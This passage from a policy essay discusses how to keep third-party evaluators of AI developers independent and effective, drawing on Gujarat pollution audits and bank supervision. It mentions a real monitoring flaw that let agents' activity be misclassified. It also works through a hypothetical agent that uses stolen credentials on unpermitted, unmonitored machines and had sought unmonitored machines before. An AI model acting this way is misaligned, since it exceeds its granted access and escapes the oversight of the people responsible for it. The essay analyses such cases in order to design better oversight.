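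The reform cost an estimated $1,300 per factory and brought benefits of $7,300, though these figures are tentative. Gujarat's regulator approved a version of it in 2012 and introduced it in January 2015, according to 3ie (2019), which helped fund the study. Software now assigns the auditors, so neither the factory nor the regulator can choose them.

### From factories to AI companies

Illinois will let each AI developer choose and pay its auditor, as Gujarat used to let factories do. A government could instead keep a list of accredited evaluators, assign them to developers and pay them from an industry levy. Paying evaluators from a levy would change little for METR, which takes no money from AI companies, but it would matter for Accenture, which Anthropic will pay. Assigning evaluators would affect both, since a developer could no longer pick the one it found easiest to work with.

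Parts of the Gujarat system would be hard to copy. A second engineer can check ten days later whether a pollution reading was right, but nobody has an equivalent measurement of whether a model would deceive its developer. An accuracy bonus might therefore just reward evaluators for agreeing with whoever checked their work. The bonus would suit narrower questions better, such as what share of agents' actions a company's monitors cover.

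Gujarat also had 42 audit firms to choose from in the first year, far more than the number of organisations now able to evaluate a frontier developer. An auditor needed only about three days a year at each factory, whereas an AI evaluator may need months to learn a company's systems. Duflo and colleagues suggest longer assignments when getting to know the client is expensive. They also warn that the people who repeat the measurements might start colluding with the auditors over time.

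### Rotation and experience

Rotation is meant to prevent cultural capture by moving inspectors on before they adopt the company's outlook. A new inspector may also ask about things her predecessor had stopped noticing. There is little direct evidence of how well rotation works. Gujarat's three-year limit did not stop auditors from inventing readings, so rotation probably achieves little as long as the company can choose a lenient replacement.

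The main drawback of shorter postings is lost knowledge. In its March pilot at Anthropic, METR found that changing a single setting could cause the company's monitoring system to misclassify agents' activity, making it much less likely that anyone would check that activity. Charnock and colleagues report that METR called this flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of Anthropic's infrastructure. If a new inspector needs six months to learn the systems, that takes up a quarter of a two-year posting but only a tenth of a five-year one.

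Five years is a long time in AI, though. An inspector finishing a five-year posting at the end of 2026 would have started before OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. Postings of two or three years seem more sensible, with staggered departures so that someone on the team always knows the company well. If an evaluation organisation has too few people to rotate, Charnock et al. suggest that colleagues who do not work at the company periodically review the findings.

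An inspector who rotates between companies can also carry secrets from one to another. Keeping her away from competitors would prevent this, but then she could not use her experience to inspect another frontier developer.

### The price of a cooling-off period

A cooling-off period addresses material capture, since an inspector has less reason to please a company that cannot hire her for two years. But the bank studies found little sign that the prospect of a job makes examiners lenient. A long ban could therefore hurt recruitment more than it helps independence.

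Charnock and colleagues suggest that evaluators might have to wait before joining either the developer they assessed, to protect their independence, or one of its competitors, to protect the developer's secrets. Because there are only five or six frontier developers, a departing evaluator couldn't work for any of them during the wait. If people leaving those companies also had to wait before becoming evaluators, as Brundage and colleagues propose for auditors, the limits on entering and leaving evaluation work would both shrink the small pool of experts.

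Paying former inspectors during a one-year ban would make the job more attractive. If 25 to 40 of them left each year and each received $200,000, this would cost $5–8 million a year. That is affordable, but some researchers would still refuse the job because the skills they lose during a year away from frontier work may matter more to them than the lost pay.

### Comparing companies and checking evaluators

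A horizontal examination helps inspectors understand what they see by letting them compare one company with the others. METR did something similar when it sent the same detailed questionnaire to Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Charnock and colleagues note that METR found some companies tracked their internal use of computing power more thoroughly than others. A resident who knew only one company might have thought its tracking was normal. But the companies supplied the answers themselves, and a deeper comparison would need similar access at all of them.

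A second team that rechecks an evaluator's work could catch both leniency and honest mistakes. Suppose an evaluator wrongly clears five incidents in a year, and the second team re-examines a random fifth of the incidents she cleared. If the team always recognises a mistake, it has about a 67% chance of finding at least one of the five. It should draw its sample from the company's full incident list, because an evaluator who wants to protect the company can leave an incident out of her report. Adding a second team also exposes the company's secrets to more people.

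Overlapping overseers go further, because each can reach its own conclusions. A company has a harder time capturing all of them, and the stricter one may catch what the other lets pass. But SIEPR, an economic policy institute at Stanford University, notes that the state and federal examiners who take turns examining American banks rarely apply the same rules in the same way. Agarwal and colleagues warn that this inconsistency can delay corrective action and cause costly swings in how banks operate.

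An AI company might get conflicting advice too. If one evaluator wanted stricter limits on what agents could do and another thought the limits unnecessary, the company would probably follow whichever advice was cheaper to follow. One body should therefore decide what the company has to do, though both evaluators should be free to publish.

Hiring people with different views and appointing a devil's advocate would cost little. Both are good ways to counter the beliefs that evaluators and AI companies' safety staff often share, because someone sceptical of AI catastrophe may notice a badly configured server that everyone else ignored. But they work only if managers tolerate disagreement. The New York Fed hired Carmen Segarra as an outside specialist and fired her after seven months.

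### Surprise visits

Gujarat's auditors arranged their visits in advance, so a factory could switch on its pollution controls for the day. Unannounced visits address this kind of evasion, and inspectors already use them in food and drug manufacturing and at nuclear sites. Charnock and colleagues expect unannounced visits by AI evaluators to be expensive, since a company might have to arrange security checks and find staff at short notice, or pause a training run. A resident inspector who already has a badge and a laptop can surprise the company much more cheaply by opening a file without asking first.

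A resident inspector still has to decide which file to examine. *The Value of Regulatory Discretion* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2018) studied a similar choice in Gujarat by doubling the rate of inspections at some factories and assigning the extra visits at random. Compliance improved only slightly. The regulator's staff had been making as many as ten inspections a year at the factories they expected to be dirtiest, and fewer than one a year at half of all factories. The researchers estimated that an inspection the regulator chose reduced pollution three times as much as a random one.

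This is good evidence for the discretion Wills wants to give supervisors. But the regulator's information about pollution was still poor, and an AI inspector's suspicions may be no better. She could choose most of her checks herself and make perhaps a fifth of them random, to catch problems nobody suspects.

### Making the company speak first

Surprise visits are little use against a problem the inspector has never heard of, but a duty to volunteer information would require the company to tell her about it. Charnock and colleagues suggest agreeing on a list of events that should prompt a review, such as a serious incident, a major jump in capability or a change in what agents are allowed to do. JPMorgan's examiners might have looked at its London portfolio much sooner if the bank had been required to report that the positions had tripled.

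A duty to notify the inspector of listed events would still depend on the company to recognise an event and admit that it was on the list. A short list would leave gaps, while a long one could produce too many trivial notices. The duty also needs a penalty for failing to report. A voluntary disclosure helped Southwest Airlines avoid punishment while it kept flying cracked planes, so a company should get credit for disclosing a problem only if it also stops the dangerous activity.

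Rules about records can support this duty. Financial firms forbid staff from discussing business on personal email or messaging services, so that supervisors can read the conversations later. An AI company could do the same, though engineers could still talk in person without leaving a record.

Employees may know things the company has not reported. A protected channel would let them contact the evaluator without going through their managers or the company's own systems, and a law could forbid retaliation. Such a channel would have suited Boeing's representatives, many of whom feared the consequences of reporting that they had been pressured. The evaluator would have to spend time on complaints that arise from grudges or misunderstandings, and some messages might contain secrets unrelated to safety. Employees would also have to trust the channel, and Charnock and colleagues warn that staff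 may censor themselves around evaluators or move sensitive discussions to places evaluators cannot see.

### A right to stay

A legal right of access helps an inspector see what she needs and report it more safely, because the company cannot refuse her the records or throw her out. It also reduces a bias in voluntary reviews, which companies may be more willing to commission when they expect good results. Until a law exists, a contract can provide part of this protection, such as a developer's promise not to sue evaluators for honest work within the agreed scope.

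The bank studies support giving supervisors legal powers, but supervisors also have to use them. JPMorgan's examiners failed to do so, and the New York Fed's team at Goldman hesitated. A right of access also gives political appointees a way into a company they dislike. If independent evaluators held that right instead of officials, the government would learn less about the company's other business, but someone would still have to decide which evaluators got access.

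### One incident under two arrangements

Suppose one of a developer's research agents finds an engineer's login details in a shared file. It uses them to run jobs on machines that it has no permission to use and the company does not monitor. Nine hours later, someone notices and cancels the login. The team records the incident as a configuration error, and a manager decides that nobody outside needs to know. Twelve days later, an engineer mentions it to a resident evaluator over lunch. The company will start a large training run on the same machines in ten days.

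In the first arrangement, the company invited the evaluator. Her contract has two months left and covers monitoring, but the company has filed the incident under security. If she asks for that one file, a manager may guess who told her, so she requests the files on all of last month's security incidents. Four days later she receives a summary that leaves out the agent's reasoning. She recommends postponing the training run until someone has read the full logs. The executive responsible for safety replies that the team has cancelled the login and solved the problem.

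She can go to the board, but it does not meet for three weeks. Her manager supports her but points out that the company will soon decide whether to renew the contract. The training run starts on time. Her next public report mentions a problem with login details, and the company redacts how the agent got in.

If the repair had taken an afternoon, the company would probably have made it, as Anthropic did when METR found unmonitored subagents. But here the evaluator is asking for an expensive delay based on a summary.

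The second arrangement is a mixed design in which a law gives evaluators access to any relevant record, and a public body appoints them and pays them from a levy. A government reader with technical training and security clearance receives their full reports. Companies must tell the evaluators within three days if an AI agent uses access that nobody gave it.

The evaluator should therefore have heard about the incident nine days before the lunch. If the manager kept quiet anyway, the company has broken the law. The evaluator opens the whole month's incident files that afternoon, reads the agent's reasoning, and learns that the agent had looked for unmonitored machines twice before. The next morning, she reports to the safety executive and the government reader at the same time. The reader consults a specialist who has examined login systems at two other developers. The specialist has seen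 the same weakness and thinks cancelling one login will not fix it. With more than a week left, the reader recommends a delay to an official who can order one.

The official may still refuse. The company says each day of delay will cost $3 million, and its engineers believe the agent only wanted spare computing power. The evaluator suspects it was trying to avoid monitoring, but she cannot prove it. Under the mixed design, she has better evidence and someone with power has seen it, but nobody can be sure what the agent would do next.

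The legal powers might also have kept her from getting the tip, because an engineer who talks freely with an invited guest may say less to someone whose reports go to the government. If so, the second arrangement depends on the company obeying the duty to notify, or on the engineer trusting the protected channel.

### Improving one link

Suppose again that each of the five links, from seeing a problem to someone acting on it, holds 80% of the time, independently of the others. All five then hold 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 of the time, or about 33%. Changing one or more links gives these results:

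| Change | How often all five links hold |
|---|---|
| None | 33% |
| One link improves to 95% | 39% |
| One link becomes perfect | 41% |
| All five improve to 90% | 59% |
| One link falls to 30% | 12% |

Even perfect access would therefore raise the total by only eight percentage points. Improving the weakest link helps most. If officials act on 30% of reports and the other links stay at 80%, doubling the 30% to 60% raises the total from 12% to 25%, while perfect access would raise it only to 15%.

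These percentages are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones. The links also affect each other. If all five always held or failed together, the chance of all five holding would be 80%. If exactly one link failed in every case, with each failing equally often, that chance would be zero, even though each link would still hold 80% of the time.

A company's attitude probably affects all five links. Suppose each link holds 95% of the time at the 70% of companies that are cooperative, and 45% of the time at the other 30%. The average for each link is still 80%, but all five now hold about 55% of the time overall. They hold together about 77% of the time at a cooperative company and 2% at an uncooperative one. If a legal right of access raised the first link at the uncooperative company from 45% to 90%, all five would hold there about 4% of the time. Raising every link there to 80% would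 bring that to 33%.
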